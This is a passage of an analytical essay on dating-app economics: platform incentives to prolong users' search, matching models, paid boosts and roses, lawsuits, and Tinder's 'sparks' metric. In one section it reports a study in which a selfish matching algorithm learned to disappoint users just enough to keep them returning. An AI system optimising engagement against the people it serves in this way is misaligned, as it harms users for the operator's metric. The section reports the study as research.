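If a share γ of relationships last, a user has 1/γ − 1 failed relationships on average before one that lasts, so:

**expected income per user = (1/γ − 1) × fee for returning**

With a $30 fee, the platform earns $30 per user if half of relationships last and $90 if a quarter do.

Faster introductions make returning to the app more attractive, so people become choosier about staying with a partner, γ falls and the platform earns more. Better information about fit also makes returning more attractive, but it improves relationships by more, so γ rises and the platform earns less. Antler and colleagues conclude that a monopoly has a reason to invest in speed but not in predicting who will suit whom. Both improvements benefit users and, if users are patient enough, lead the monopoly to lower its fee.

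The platform in this model benefits when people find dates quickly but lasting partners slowly. Match counts can't show whether a real platform acts on that incentive. Match Group reported a rise in matches and contact exchanges on Hinge, but that rise would be expected whether the company serves its users well or follows the incentives in this model.

The result depends on where the app's revenue comes from. Newcomers pay nothing, and their number doesn't depend on how many relationships last. If an app with a good record of lasting relationships could attract more newcomers or charge them to join, it would recover some of the value of better information.

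### An algorithm that learns to bring people back

A platform that wants people to return can't treat them too badly, because some will give up. Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues (2019), in *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners*, ask how much users can lose under this constraint. They score the quality of each pairing from 0 to 1 and compare a fair algorithm, which maximises the total quality of all pairings, with a selfish one, which maximises the expected number of users on the site.

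The researchers assume that people return most often after a mediocre match, since those with a terrible match give up on the site and those with a perfect one no longer need it. In their simplest example, a person whose match has quality *u* returns with probability *u*(1 − *u*). This probability is 0.09 for a match of quality 0.9 and 0.25 for one of quality 0.5, so the selfish algorithm recommends the worse match.

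The price of anarchy is a term from game theory for the efficiency lost when people or firms pursue their own interests. Here it is the worst-case ratio of the total quality under the selfish algorithm to the best possible total. Abeliuk and colleagues prove that, for this return function, the ratio is at least 0.18 however many users there are. This guarantee is weak, since users could still lose up to 82% of the possible benefit. It is not an estimate of what they lose on any actual site.

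The researchers also ran an experiment in which slot machines stood in for partners. Participants played in groups of six, half under each algorithm, with 13 machines available. In each of ten rounds, a player could keep the current machine, ask for a different one, or stop and collect six cents for every round left unplayed. Players had to find out by trial how well a machine paid, but the algorithms had this information. The selfish algorithm learned from players' choices which payoffs led them to ask for another machine.

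Players earned more under the fair algorithm, up to about twice as much. Under the selfish one, they asked for new machines at least 50% more often, and the machines they got were slightly worse on average than randomly assigned ones. When good machines were scarce, players under the selfish algorithm earned on average exactly what they would have got by not playing. The algorithm had learned from players' choices how little it could give them before they stopped asking for new machines, even though it had no information about the six cents.

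This is good evidence that an algorithm rewarded for repeat requests can learn to disappoint people without anyone planning it. But slot machines, unlike people on a dating app, can't reject a player, and no dating app knows the value of each pairing in advance. The return function may also be wrong for mutual likes, since people with more matches were more likely to stay on the Japanese platform that Kishimoto and colleagues studied.

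### When mismatches lose money

*Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (Wittbrodt, 2026) also studies a monopoly that maximizes revenue, but reaches the opposite conclusion to Gieselmann. In the model, the platform doesn't know who is popular and offers two subscription tiers, each with its own price and mix of people to meet. Couples bargain over how to split the value of their relationship, and they search again when they break up.

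Popular users might choose the cheaper tier if the platform charges too much for the premium one. Sellers often make the cheap version worse to prevent this, as airlines do with cramped seats, so we might expect a dating platform to fill its basic tier with mismatches.

That would backfire, because a mismatch for a less popular user is a meeting with a popular person. Suppose a relationship is worth 1 to a less popular couple, 2 to a mixed couple and 4 to a popular couple. Having a popular partner instead of a less popular one then adds 1 to the value of a less popular user's relationship, but 2 to the value of a popular user's. Putting popular people in the basic tier therefore makes it more tempting to popular users, whom the platform wants in the premium tier.

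Mismatches also reduce total value, since two mixed couples are worth 4 in total, while one popular couple and one less popular couple are worth 5. Users will therefore pay less overall, and the platform has to offer popular users a bigger discount to keep them in the premium tier. Wittbrodt proves that the most profitable platform sorts users perfectly, even if they pay only while they are searching. A longer search brings in more monthly payments but lowers what people will pay each month.

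The two models agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, the platform sorts people perfectly when it can set prices that reflect what each type of user gets. In Gieselmann's model, the platform chooses to mismatch people when it has to charge everyone the same fee or a fee below what they would pay, or when it earns its money from ads.

Wittbrodt's result also needs what he calls the no-holdout condition, which ensures that less popular people accept each other instead of waiting for someone popular:

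**value of a less popular couple > [2k ÷ (1 + k)] × value of a mixed couple**

Here *k* is the rate at which a searching user meets available partners on a perfectly sorted platform, divided by twice the sum of the break-up rate and the rate at which people discount the future. With values of 1 and 2, *k* must be below one third, which means that people who don't discount the future are single more than 60% of the time. Whatever the values, the condition fails once *k* reaches 1. Without discounting, that happens if people are single a third of the time or less. The condition is therefore hard to meet for an app whose users find partners quickly and stay with them for years.

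When the condition fails, mismatches can increase a platform's earnings, though they don't always. In one of Wittbrodt's numerical examples, half of the users are popular, and a couple is worth 0.01 if neither partner is popular, 0.5 if one is and 1 if both are. Less popular users refuse each other and so remain available to popular ones. A platform where 90% of meetings are between the two types earns about 55% more than the best platform without mismatches, while the total value of all couples falls slightly. In another example, mismatches raise the total value by more than 4%.

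Even with perfect sorting, the platform may exclude less popular users altogether so that it can charge popular ones more. For example, with values of 1, 2 and 4 and *k* at 0.25, it serves both groups if a quarter of users are popular, but only the popular group if half are.

Wittbrodt also considers a platform that can control how often people meet anyone at all. The platform may slow down the basic tier, because this makes it less tempting to popular users without affecting the premium tier. Some users could then wait longer than necessary, even though everyone they eventually meet suits them.

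### Reputation, network effects and competition

Match Group denies that it profits when users fail to find a partner. In a statement reported by Michigan Public (2024), the company said its business was "not driven by keeping users engaged on the apps, but by successful outcomes", and mentioned the wedding invitations and love stories it receives. Couples who met on an app advertise it to others, and a company known for wasting people's time would struggle to attract new customers.

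The $30 example shows roughly how strong this effect has to be. If 1,000 people join and 10% of users leave each month, the app settles at 10,000 users. If better matching raises the share who leave to 20%, the app needs 2,000 new users a month to stay the same size. Each additional person who leaves with a partner therefore has to bring in one new subscriber, or two per couple. That seems possible for a young app that most single people haven't tried, but it is much harder for one they have all heard of. In Çeldir, Cho and Hwang's model, too, a platform with more room to grow gains more from producing matches.

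Every user eventually leaves, though, and the company loses little revenue by finding a partner for someone who was about to give up. A user with a 10% monthly chance of leaving can be expected to pay another $300, compared with only $60 for a user with a 50% chance. If the second user leaves because they found a partner rather than because they were dissatisfied, the benefit to the app's reputation could easily be worth more than $60.

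Reputation can discourage a platform from prolonging the search only if users can tell good matching from bad. Users don't know whom the app left out, so they can't tell whether they were unlucky or badly matched. Even informed users may have no better alternative. In Gieselmann's model, users know the matching rule exactly and still pay, because their only other option is not to use the platform. However, the model fixes the number of new arrivals, so it leaves out any growth that successful matching might bring.

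Network effects, which make an app more useful the more people are on it, can give a platform a reason either to prolong the search or to shorten it. Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018), in *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, find that network effects typically encourage less precise matching, because each user who leaves makes the service less valuable to those who remain. Network effects are often cited in the companies' defence, but that defence holds only if successful couples attract more users than the app loses when they leave.

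Competition is a better reason to expect good matching. In Wu and colleagues' model, a matchmaker with more power over prices provides worse matching technology when clients value the service highly, because it loses more money each time one leaves. Two of the researchers explain in INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?* that strong competition keeps profit margins low and pushes companies to improve. But if users are patient, they will accept a cheap, less effective service, so even competing matchmakers have little reason to offer a better one.

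Pricing power has the opposite effect in Gieselmann's model, where it leads to perfect sorting. The difference probably comes from how the platform collects the money. A platform that can charge the full value of a relationship in one payment loses nothing when the couple leave, while one that charges a high monthly fee loses a lot. In the INSEAD article, the researchers favour commissions, or the large up-front fees that some expensive matchmakers charge to cover a longer period.

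Abeliuk and colleagues also find that competition gives a selfish platform a reason to offer better matches. They assume that people who want to date again are more likely to switch to a rival after a worse match, and that those who switch rarely return. With the return function *u*(1 − *u*), a selfish monopoly does best by giving each user a match of quality 0.5. With a rival, the best quality for the platform rises to about 0.71 if people who have switched have a 10% chance of coming back in each period, and to 0.90 if they have a 1% chance.

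Competition may be too weak to deter platforms from prolonging the search. Someone who leaves Tinder for Hinge, OkCupid, Plenty of Fish or Match is still Match Group's customer. Gieselmann also cites a 2024 study in which users saw even Tinder and Bumble, which have different owners, as nearly independent products rather than substitutes.

### Evidence of withholding

These models all show when a platform would profit from worse matching. None of the studies contains records of a dating company withholding people it expected to suit a user. In the INSEAD article, Wu and Padmanabhan say they are not accusing matchmaking firms of deliberately providing substandard technology.

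The closest thing to testimony comes from the recruiting industry. A senior executive complained to the researchers that the firm's matching technology satisfied clients faster than its sales team could replace them. The firm then experimented with less effective technology. This is a single second-hand story about an unnamed company, and the article doesn't report the outcome, but it shows that managers can notice this incentive and act on it.

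Other material is less direct. Gieselmann cites a lawsuit filed against Match Group in February 2024, *Oksayan v. MatchGroup Inc.*, which alleges that the company's notifications prey on users' fear of missing out on matches. The allegation concerns capturing attention rather than withholding good partners. *Links #30*, a blogger's notes on an account of how dating apps work internally, reports that the companies care only about retention and that predicting whom users will like is a solved problem. Even if both claims are true, a company could pursue retention by giving people more matches.

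Some companies have tried to increase matches, including the American app that let Rios and colleagues test their look-ahead method on real users. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, in which apps hold back matches of every kind. It doesn't rule out the incentive that Antler and colleagues identified, because a platform could supply plenty of matches and still invest little in finding ones that last.

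The weakest step in the usual argument is the claim that companies know which matches are good. They see little of what happens off the app, so they would struggle to identify the future couples they would need to keep apart. Gieselmann's mechanism requires much less knowledge, because the platform only has to predict who will refuse whom. CoupLink already predicts returned likes fairly well.

An auditor with access to a company's records could look for that kind of withholding. For each user, the auditor would compare the profiles shown with those that the company's own models rated most likely to lead to a match, and check whether the gap was wider for users who were paying or likely to find a partner and leave. A gap alone would prove little, because CoupLink's cap on expected matches also keeps promising pairs apart, to spread attention more widely. The auditor would have to use the company's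 code, internal experiments or engineering targets to find out what it was trying to maximise when it passed over promising matches.

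## Paying to be seen

A dating company can make money by selling places in its ranking, without prolonging anyone's search. In its annual report for 2025, Match Group attributes most of what users pay to subscriptions and a smaller part to single purchases. These purchases let users promote themselves for a while or stand out to one person, and subscriptions often include similar benefits.

### What the apps sell

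A boost moves the buyer's profile towards the front of other people's queues. On Tinder it lasts 30 minutes and brings up to ten times as many views, according to Tinder's *What is Boost?* Hinge sells boosts of one hour or 24 hours, and HingeX, the more expensive of its two subscriptions, includes a weaker boost that is always on. Bumble, Match Group's main rival, calls its version Spotlight and recommends using it between 6 and 10 p.m., when most users are active, although buyers who follow this advice will also compete with each other.

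Other purchases change the order of the likes waiting for a person's answer. Tinder's most expensive standard subscription, Platinum, includes Priority Likes, which recipients see before likes from non-subscribers. Likes from HingeX subscribers stay near the top for seven days. Hinge's *Subscriber Experience* gives the order as roses, the latest like of any kind, priority likes and then the rest.

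A rose on Hinge is a like with a visible mark. Each user gets one free rose a week, which doesn't carry over, and can buy more in packs of 3, 12 or 50. Bumble's SuperSwipe also shows strong interest and moves the sender forward.

Hinge and Tinder also have separate feeds of sought-after people. Anyone can open Hinge's Standouts but can respond there only with a rose. Tinder gives every user one Top Pick a day and gives Gold and Platinum subscribers a full set.

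Finally, the apps sell lists of people who have already liked the user. Tinder reserves its list for Gold and Platinum subscribers. According to Bumble's *Viewing who's liked you*, Bumble shows a grid or a blurred stack of profiles, depending on the subscription. Hinge shows these people to free users one at a time and to subscribers all at once.

| Purchase | Effect on exposure | What the other person learns |
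|---|---|---|
| Boost or Spotlight | More people see the buyer | Nothing, on Hinge |
| Priority like | People the buyer has liked see the buyer sooner | Nothing, on Hinge |
| Rose or SuperSwipe | The recipient sees the sender sooner | The sender is especially interested |
| Feed of sought-after profiles | People in the feed get extra exposure | Nothing until the viewer responds |
| List of admirers | The buyer's own exposure stays the same | Nothing until the buyer responds |

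The list of admirers is the only paid feature that mainly gives the buyer information. It still affects exposure a little, because the buyer may look at people who would otherwise have waited much longer to be seen.

### A fixed number of showings

Boosts move exposure from one user to another unless people start looking at more profiles. Suppose 100 equally popular women share 1,000 showings, and the app gives anyone who buys a boost ten times the normal weight. If *b* women buy one:

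**each buyer's exposure = 1,000 × 10 ÷ (100 + 9b)**

Everyone else gets a tenth of that.

| Number of buyers | Showings per buyer | Showings per non-buyer | Gini coefficient for exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 92 | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 53 | 5.3 | 0.43 |
| 24 | 32 | 3.2 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 18 | 1.8 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 10 | – | 0 |

If one woman buys a boost, she gains 82 showings and the other women lose very little exposure. With ten buyers, each gets much less for her money, and the women who didn't buy lose nearly half of their exposure. Inequality peaks when about a quarter of the women buy. If all 100 buy, each is back at ten showings, although she has paid the company for a boost.

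If one woman stopped paying while the other 99 continued, she would get only one showing. Each woman is therefore paying to keep the exposure she used to get for free.

The example also shows that buyers can get much less than the maximum in an "up to" claim. When ten women buy, each gets ten times as much exposure as a non-buyer but only 5.3 times her own usual amount. Tinder's *Used Boost or Super Boost and didn't get any new matches* offers up to 100 times as many views for a Super Boost, but doesn't give an average or guarantee a match.

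Boosts can also lower the total number of likes. Suppose 5% of viewers like the only user who buys a boost, and 10% like each of the others. Her boost raises her own likes from 0.5 to 4.6, but the total falls from 99.5 to 95.4. The total could rise instead if the app had underestimated her appeal. A boost would then show her to viewers she had missed because the app ranked her by past likes, and perhaps lead to better recommendations afterwards.

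The number of showings isn't completely fixed. Tinder and Hinge limit how many likes free users can send, so subscribers with unlimited likes may browse longer and give other people more exposure. They may also send more likes to people who already have too many.

### When a payment shows interest

Paying to move up a list can help both people if the recipient learns something useful from it. Suppose 40 men have liked Clara, two of them are especially keen, and she has time to look at four profiles. If she can't tell the men apart, each keen man has a 10% chance of being among the four. If every man has one rose and gives it to the woman he likes best, Clara sees both keen men. If 20 of the 40 men send her roses, including the two keen ones, each keen man's chance is 20%. If all 40 send roses, his chance is 10% again.

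The rose therefore has to be scarce, but Hinge doesn't have to sell it. *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American Economic Association lets economics job candidates signal special interest to up to two employers. With only two signals, a candidate has to choose carefully, whether rich or poor. Hinge's free weekly rose works the same way, whereas a bought rose reflects both interest and spare money. Three roses for $10 may be a serious expense for Ben and a trivial one for Karl, and Clara can't tell which of them made a sacrifice to send her one.

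Bulk discounts weaken the signal further. A Tinder Super Like, which also shows special interest, costs $3.33 each in a pack of three but $1.50 each in a pack of 50, according to *Swipe Right to Pay* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative.

Yoo and colleagues cite 2015 research by Lee and Niederle in which signalling interest made a dating request more likely to succeed. Recipients responded more strongly to the signal when the sender was considered more attractive than they were. A Rose may therefore help least when someone sends it to a much more popular person, which is how many people will use Roses in Standouts.

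Hinge tells subscribers that a priority like looks the same as any other and that nobody will know they are using a boost, so these purchases can't signal anything. Hiding them may spare buyers embarrassment, but the features only move attention towards people who pay. Bumble has changed its claims about SuperSwipe. At launch, the company tweeted that SuperSwipe "isn't about paying to get noticed", as Fortune (2017) reported. Bumble's *What is SuperSwipe?* now promises that senders will appear at the front of the queue and "get noticed faster".

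### Who buys, and what they gain

More than a quarter of single Americans who use online dating services pay for them, at an average of about $19 a month, according to the Groundwork Collaborative. These figures don't show whether the people who pay are richer or less popular than other users, or how many of them buy boosts. Boosts would spread attention more evenly if mostly overlooked people bought them, and would concentrate it further if popular people did.

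Some users have also paid more than others for the same service. The group cites a 2022 study by Mozilla and Consumers International, which found that Tinder Plus cost people aged 30 to 49 an average of 65.3% more than people aged 18 to 29.

Most claims about the benefits of paying come from the companies. In 2017 Tinder claimed that its paying users received 60% more likes than its free users (Bach, 2017). People who pay may also swipe more and take more care over their profiles, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from paying.

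A randomised trial provides much better evidence about lists of admirers. In 2016 a North American dating platform gave half of 100,000 recently registered users a paid feature free for 30 days. The feature showed them whether the person on the screen had already liked them. Users without it could find out only by liking that person first. *So, Who Likes You?* (Bapna, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports that the feature increased women's matches by 14.4% and men's by 11.5%. Women also sent 7.4% more messages.

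Yoo and colleagues, who analysed the same experiment, suggest that people hold back from liking someone because they fear rejection, and that knowing that the other person has already liked them removes this fear. When users with the feature matched with people who had already liked them, the couples differed more in age, education, body type and race than couples in the control group, but were closer in desirability. The researchers also simulated the market and ranked partners by how much each user would prefer them. In one version, the feature improved the average partner's ranking slightly, by 2.28 percentage points for women and 1.14 for men.

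This is good evidence that the information helps the people who receive it. It is weaker evidence that giving everyone the information would help, because the 100,000 users were less than 1% of the platform's population, and some of their extra matches may have taken attention away from other people. The trial also provides no evidence about boosts, whose benefits shrink as more people buy them.

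Charging for the list of admirers gives a company a reason not to help free users find those admirers in other ways. The test by Rios and colleagues suggests that showing admirers more often can increase matches, but an app that put them first in everyone's queue would leave subscribers with less to pay for. There is no evidence here that any company delays showing admirers for this reason.

### Standouts and "Hinge Jail"

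*Swipe Right to Pay*, which the Groundwork Collaborative published in February 2026, accuses dating apps of preventing good matches because failed connections are more profitable. Economists disagree about when that would be true. The group's complaints about prices are easier to check. It reports that the monthly price of Tinder Plus rose from $9.99 to $24.99 and that Tinder cut the free allowance of Super Likes from one a day to one a month. The group acknowledges that what Plus includes may have changed. Higher prices and smaller allowances show that companies charge more for visibility, but not that they hide compatible people from users.

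The group also reports that users suspect apps of shadowbanning, or secretly making someone's profile less visible. The companies deny it, and the group calls the practice unfalsifiable. A sudden drop in matches can have other causes. In the boost example, a woman's showings fell from 10 to 5.3 because other people bought ten boosts, although nobody had penalised her.

The group's most specific charge is about Standouts, a feed some users call "Hinge Jail" or "Rose Jail". It argues that Hinge puts the people a user is most likely to want in this feed, where only a rose can reach them, and then sells the roses. It insists that these people are no more selective and no less available than others, and are out of reach only because Hinge programmed the app that way.

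Hinge had answered this complaint two years earlier. McLeod, then its chief executive, told Ventresca that people have to send roses in Standouts because the feed gives less weight to who will like them back. He said a rose was twice as effective at getting someone a date, and that roses would mean nothing if everyone had an unlimited number. He also denied that the algorithm steers people towards paid accounts, saying that limiting users' experience to make them pay would hurt the company's growth.

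Even if a rose doubles the chance of a date, that chance may still be small. If 1% of ordinary likes to a very popular person led to a date, 2% of roses would. At $10 for three roses, each date would cost about $167. McLeod did not explain how Hinge measured the effect. People probably save roses for those they like most and write to them more carefully, so the roses themselves may account for only part of the difference.

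The Groundwork Collaborative gives no evidence that the people in the Standouts feed are as available as anyone else, and Hinge describes them as receiving so much attention that they may no longer be looking for a match. Making it harder to like them could reduce congestion, but Hinge could do that by giving each user one free rose a week and selling none.

Standouts also gives extra exposure to people who already attract the most attention. At launch, the feed showed the people Hinge's algorithm selected as the best matches, according to Global Dating Insights' *Hinge Reveals 'Standouts' and Roses Features With Streamlined Redesign*. Hinge now says it shows the profiles "catching the most attention", tailored to the user's preferences and activity.

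Whether Hinge holds back the people in Standouts depends on how often they appear in Discover, the main feed, where users can reach them with an ordinary like. Hinge says some of them may appear there later but doesn't guarantee it. If they appear there as often as they would without Standouts, free users lose nothing. If Hinge removes them from Discover, a free user can reach only one of them a week, although the selection in Standouts changes every day. Hinge could settle the question by publishing how often they appear in Discover.

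The Groundwork Collaborative wants lawmakers to ban apps from making compatible people harder to contact without payment. It would also ban companies from reducing a user's visibility without notice unless the user has broken a disclosed rule. The second ban might apply to CoupLink's cap on expected matches, which reduces the exposure of women who are expected to get many matches, even if they have broken no rule. Boosts also reduce other users' visibility without notice, so a strict reading of the ban could threaten boosts as a product.

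### In court

The 2024 class action *Oksayan v. MatchGroup* accuses Match Group of designing Tinder, Hinge and The League to addict people to paying. It alleges that game-like features keep users in a "perpetual pay-to-play" loop, according to Top Class Actions (2024). Match Group called the claims "preposterous" and pointed to the many people who had deleted its apps after starting relationships through them.

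The company also argued that users had agreed to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. A magistrate judge accepted this in December 2024 and put the case on hold. The plaintiffs have to bring their claims individually, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* (2024). The court case has since ended without a decision on whether the apps are addictive. MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025) reported the termination in December 2025.

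A Bumble user sued the company, accusing it of exaggerating the effects of two paid visibility features, SuperSwipe and Spotlight. This case also went to arbitration, on a federal court's order in 2022. The user said he hadn't seen the screen presenting the new terms, but the Ninth Circuit called that claim "conclusory and self-serving" in *Alkutkar v. Bumble Inc* (2025).

In a 2025 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Match Group agreed to pay $14 million, stop misrepresenting its guarantees, stop locking customers out of accounts they had paid for, and make it easier to cancel Match.com, according to the FTC's *Match Group, Inc*. The agency's summary of the terms does not mention boosts or ranking.

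## Conversations, dates and what users want

Users who buy a boost get more views, but most people join a dating app for something several steps beyond that. Tinder now judges its work by whether two people who match go on to have a conversation, which is closer to what users want. One of Spencer Rascoff's first moves after becoming chief executive of Match Group in 2025 was to ask employees what success looked like. Umoh (2026), in *Tinder's CEO is betting that better conversations can rescue a stagnant business*, reports that Rascoff got blank stares, and that the employees who did answer often named the profit targets promised to Wall Street.

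### Why six exchanges

Rascoff introduced a companywide measure called sparks, based on conversations between matched users that reach at least six exchanges. Tinder had analysed millions of messages and found that conversations of that length seemed more likely to turn into flirting and plans to meet. It is unclear whether six exchanges means six messages from each person or six altogether.

A long conversation can predict a date without making one more likely. If each exchange has a 5% chance of producing a plan to meet, regardless of what came before, a chat of three exchanges has a 14% chance of producing a plan and a chat of twelve has a 46% chance. The longer chat does better only because it contains more exchanges, so any cut-off would appear to work. To show that a cut-off of six is special, Tinder would have to publish how the chance of a date changes from one exchange to the next.

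What people write matters too. *Talk Tinder to me*, a thesis on 198 Tinder conversations supplied by 49 people, reports that intimacy, reciprocity and similarity made a conversation more likely to lead to WhatsApp or a date. The sample is small, and people willing to share their chats may be unusual. Still, six exchanges about where to have dinner are probably a better sign that two people will meet than six about the weather.

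*What Happens After You Both Swipe Right* (2016), an earlier study of messages on a mobile dating app, counts a conversation as a success if the pair exchange phone numbers. About half of opening messages got a reply, and most of the resulting conversations led to an exchange of numbers within the first 20 messages. Some pairs therefore leave the app quite early, and if a spark needs twelve messages, Tinder may miss successful conversations that moved elsewhere before then.

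Hinge also judged messages by whether users went on to exchange phone numbers. It found that messages containing the word "sorry" were 56% less likely to lead to an exchange, according to Fortune (2016). People often apologise for replying late, so the delay rather than the word could explain much of the difference.

### What the filings show

Match Group's own measure counts people, so a user with ten long conversations counts once. Match Group's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) define Sparks as the number of users in six-way conversations, and Sparks Coverage as the percentage of users who have one in a given period. The two should be linked:

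**Sparks = number of users × Sparks Coverage**

The company publishes only changes from a year earlier, so outsiders don't know whether 5% or 50% of Tinder's users have a spark in a month. The changes fit the formula if "users" means monthly active users. The table combines those remarks with Match Group's *MTCH Q4 2025 Earnings Call* and *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026).

| Tinder, change from a year earlier | Monthly users | Sparks Coverage | Change in Sparks implied by the formula | Change in Sparks reported |
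|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | −10% | −1% | −11% | −11% |
| December 2025 | −9% (whole quarter) | +4% | −5% | −5% |
| March 2026 | −7% | +6% | −1% | −1% |
| April to June 2026 | −7% | +2% | −5% | −4% |

In each of the last three rows, a larger share of users had a long conversation, but the number who did was smaller because Tinder had lost users.

Coverage can rise without anybody being better off. If an app has 1,000 users, of whom 300 have a spark, and 70 of the others leave, coverage rises from 30% to 32.3%, a relative increase of 7.5%. Tinder lost 7% of its monthly users in the year to March 2026. Departures of this kind could account for the whole 6% rise in its coverage, but they probably don't, because Tinder lost users even faster in the year to March 2025 and coverage fell slightly. Still, to find out whether its app works better, a company should follow the same people over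 time or compare randomly chosen groups of new users.

### Matches up, payers down

In October 2026 Umoh reported that Tinder's matches had risen 14% in a year and that more users were reaching the spark threshold. But in the second quarter, revenue fell 1% to about $457 million, the number of paying users fell 5% to 8.5 million, and daily users fell 4%.

The claim about more users needs care, because the number of users with a spark also fell by 4% that quarter. Rascoff may have meant the share of users, or a later period. Tinder updated its recommendations in mid-July, and Match Group reported that both measures were "substantially higher" by the end of that month, but gave no figure.

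If the 14% rise in matches applied to the second quarter, matches per monthly user rose by about 23% while Sparks Coverage rose by 2%. Most of the additional matches would then have led to short conversations or none, or gone to people who already had a long conversation. Umoh doesn't say which period the 14% covers, so this comparison is rough.

Falling revenue doesn't show that sparks are a bad measure. Rascoff expects better conversations to improve retention first, then the number of users, and revenue last. Match Group also chose to give up some revenue, estimating that tests and product changes at Tinder reduced it by about $8 million in the quarter. Otherwise, revenue would have been slightly higher than a year earlier. The number of payers can fall for years after an app loses its appeal, and some who leave have found a partner.

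The improvements don't show that the measure worked either. Less than a year before, daily users were falling by roughly 10%, so a 4% fall is an improvement, and the share of existing users still active after 30 days rose 1%. But over the same period Tinder also changed its marketing, added features and introduced face verification in more countries, any of which could have helped. Match Group's later results don't settle the matter, because they cover all its apps. Its revenue fell 2.5% and its payers 5% in the third quarter, according to StockStory's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026).

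Rascoff told investors in February 2026 that the company's data "indicates that sparks drive retention". Three months later the company called this a belief, which seems closer to what the published evidence can support, because people who are keen to meet someone both write longer messages and keep opening the app.

Tinder tried several changes together in one country, Australia. In December 2024 the number of Australian users with a spark was down 14% from a year earlier, and in December 2025 it was down around 8%. Match Group presented this as a sign that the turnaround was working, but the worldwide figure also improved by six points, from −11% to −5%. Coverage improved by four points in Australia and five worldwide. There is no sign in these figures that Australia did better than everywhere else, though Tinder may have been making some of the same changes elsewhere, which would hide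 their effect.

### Four awkward cases

Any measure based on conversations will misjudge some of them.

Ben and Dana write to each other every evening for three weeks, and then Dana stops replying. Tinder's measure counts this as a success for both. If they wanted a relationship, they would have been better off finding out on the second day that this match wouldn't lead to one.

If two people exchange four messages, agree on a date and meet, Tinder records no spark. An app that optimised for sparks would therefore slightly favour good talkers who are slow to meet over people who arrange a date after a few messages.

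Some dating-app users have a language model write their side of a conversation, a practice called chatfishing. The headline of *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (Fullerton, 2026) says it is on the rise. Six exchanges used to require some effort, which is presumably part of the reason they predicted a date. If half of all long conversations now took one person no effort, six exchanges would be a weaker sign of interest than they were when Tinder analysed its old messages. Hinge has a feature that uses AI to suggest opening lines, according to Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026), and a shy person who borrows one may then have a real conversation. But a company that helps write its users' messages can't treat the length of their conversations as independent evidence of interest.

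If Clara already has five long conversations and a new ranking brings her three more, the total number of conversations rises but Sparks stays the same, because it already counts her as one user with a spark. Sparks resembles effective matches in this respect.

However, the men a woman talks to also count towards coverage. If an app has ten women and ten men, and only Clara and Ben have a long conversation, coverage is 2 out of 20, or 10%. If Clara also has long conversations with three more men, it rises to 25%. If those three men each talk to a different woman instead, it rises to 40%. Coverage rises more when attention is spread out, but it still rises when Clara has all the new conversations and the other nine women have none. Publishing separate figures for women and men would show the difference, because coverage among women stays at 10% in the first case and rises to 40% in the second.

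| Case | Total matches | Total long conversations | Sparks Coverage | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Dana write for weeks and never meet | Up | Up | Up, if either had no other spark | No change |
| Karl and Eva agree to meet after four messages | Up | No change | No change | Up |
| A language model writes Tom's messages | Up | Up | Up, if either person had no other spark | Up only if they meet |
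| Clara starts three more long conversations | Up | Up | Up only for men who had none | Up only if they meet |

Hinge encourages users to write more with a feature called Signals, which puts a badge on the profiles of people who complete their profile, answer messages and have what the company calls meaningful conversations. Subscribers can choose to see only people with a badge. Match Group reports that the feature has led to more conversations. The number of conversations would rise whether the badge encouraged people to be considerate or to keep up chats they had lost interest in. The filter also shifts exposure towards people with a badge, so someone who prefers to meet quickly could become harder to find.

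### Asking people whether they met

Match Group says Hinge's one objective is to help users "get out on great dates". In 2018 Hinge introduced We Met, a feature that privately asks people who have exchanged phone numbers whether they went on a date and, if so, whether they would like to see that type of person again. Hinge uses the answers in later recommendations. It reported that in early tests 90% of those who gave feedback had a great first date and 72% wanted a second.

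Those percentages probably make the app look better than it is. People may be more willing to answer after a good date, and anyone who met without first swapping numbers on Hinge never gets the question. But We Met has an advantage over most surveys because two people can report on the same date. If each answers 40% of the time, independently, Hinge hears from at least one of them for 64% of dates. When both answer, the company can also see how often one person liked the date and the other didn't, which it couldn't learn from counting messages.

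Dates are too rare for these surveys to replace likes in training a recommender, but the answers could be used to check its results. If a new ranking raised matches by 15% and left reported dates unchanged, Hinge would know that the extra matches weren't worth much.

In research on messages sent after dates, Hinge describes great dates that become missed connections because nobody follows up. The app has little influence over whether people follow up, which is a reason not to judge a recommender entirely by whether couples stay together.

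Hinge has also tried to shorten the conversation. Its Date Ideas feature lets people propose an activity and a time on their profile. Match Group says nearly 9% of users in the test adopted it, one of the highest rates it has seen for a new profile feature. Adoption shows that people like the idea of proposing a date, but the company doesn't report how many more of them went on one.

### Services that arrange the date

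Some services skip the conversation. On Breeze, the Dutch app in the discrimination case, two people who match enter when they are free, and Breeze books them a table at a partner venue. It charges for each date instead of a subscription (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Dating apps are trying to cure swiping fatigue*). Marco van der Woude, one of the founders, argues that people learn more about compatibility from a short date than from weeks of texting, and with less anxiety.

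This solves part of the measurement problem, because Breeze knows which dates it has booked. It also limits congestion in a way that chat doesn't, since someone with two free evenings can't go on ten dates. The company also earns nothing from a month of swiping that leads to no dates.

An app that charges by the date still earns money from dates that don't lead to a relationship. At a hypothetical price of $10 per date, someone who meets a partner on the second date pays $20, while someone who has ten disappointing dates pays $100. Charging this way removes the app's incentive to prolong chats, but the app still has an incentive to arrange dates that are just pleasant enough to make users want to go on another with somebody else.

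A date is also far riskier for users than a conversation. One woman told Marketplace about meeting a man from Hinge who had lied about having a job and then mentioned that he had taken ketamine, and she started to feel unsafe. A count of dates would include this one. Some people use weeks of messages to decide whether it is safe to meet a stranger, so a service that removes the chat has to do some of that checking itself.

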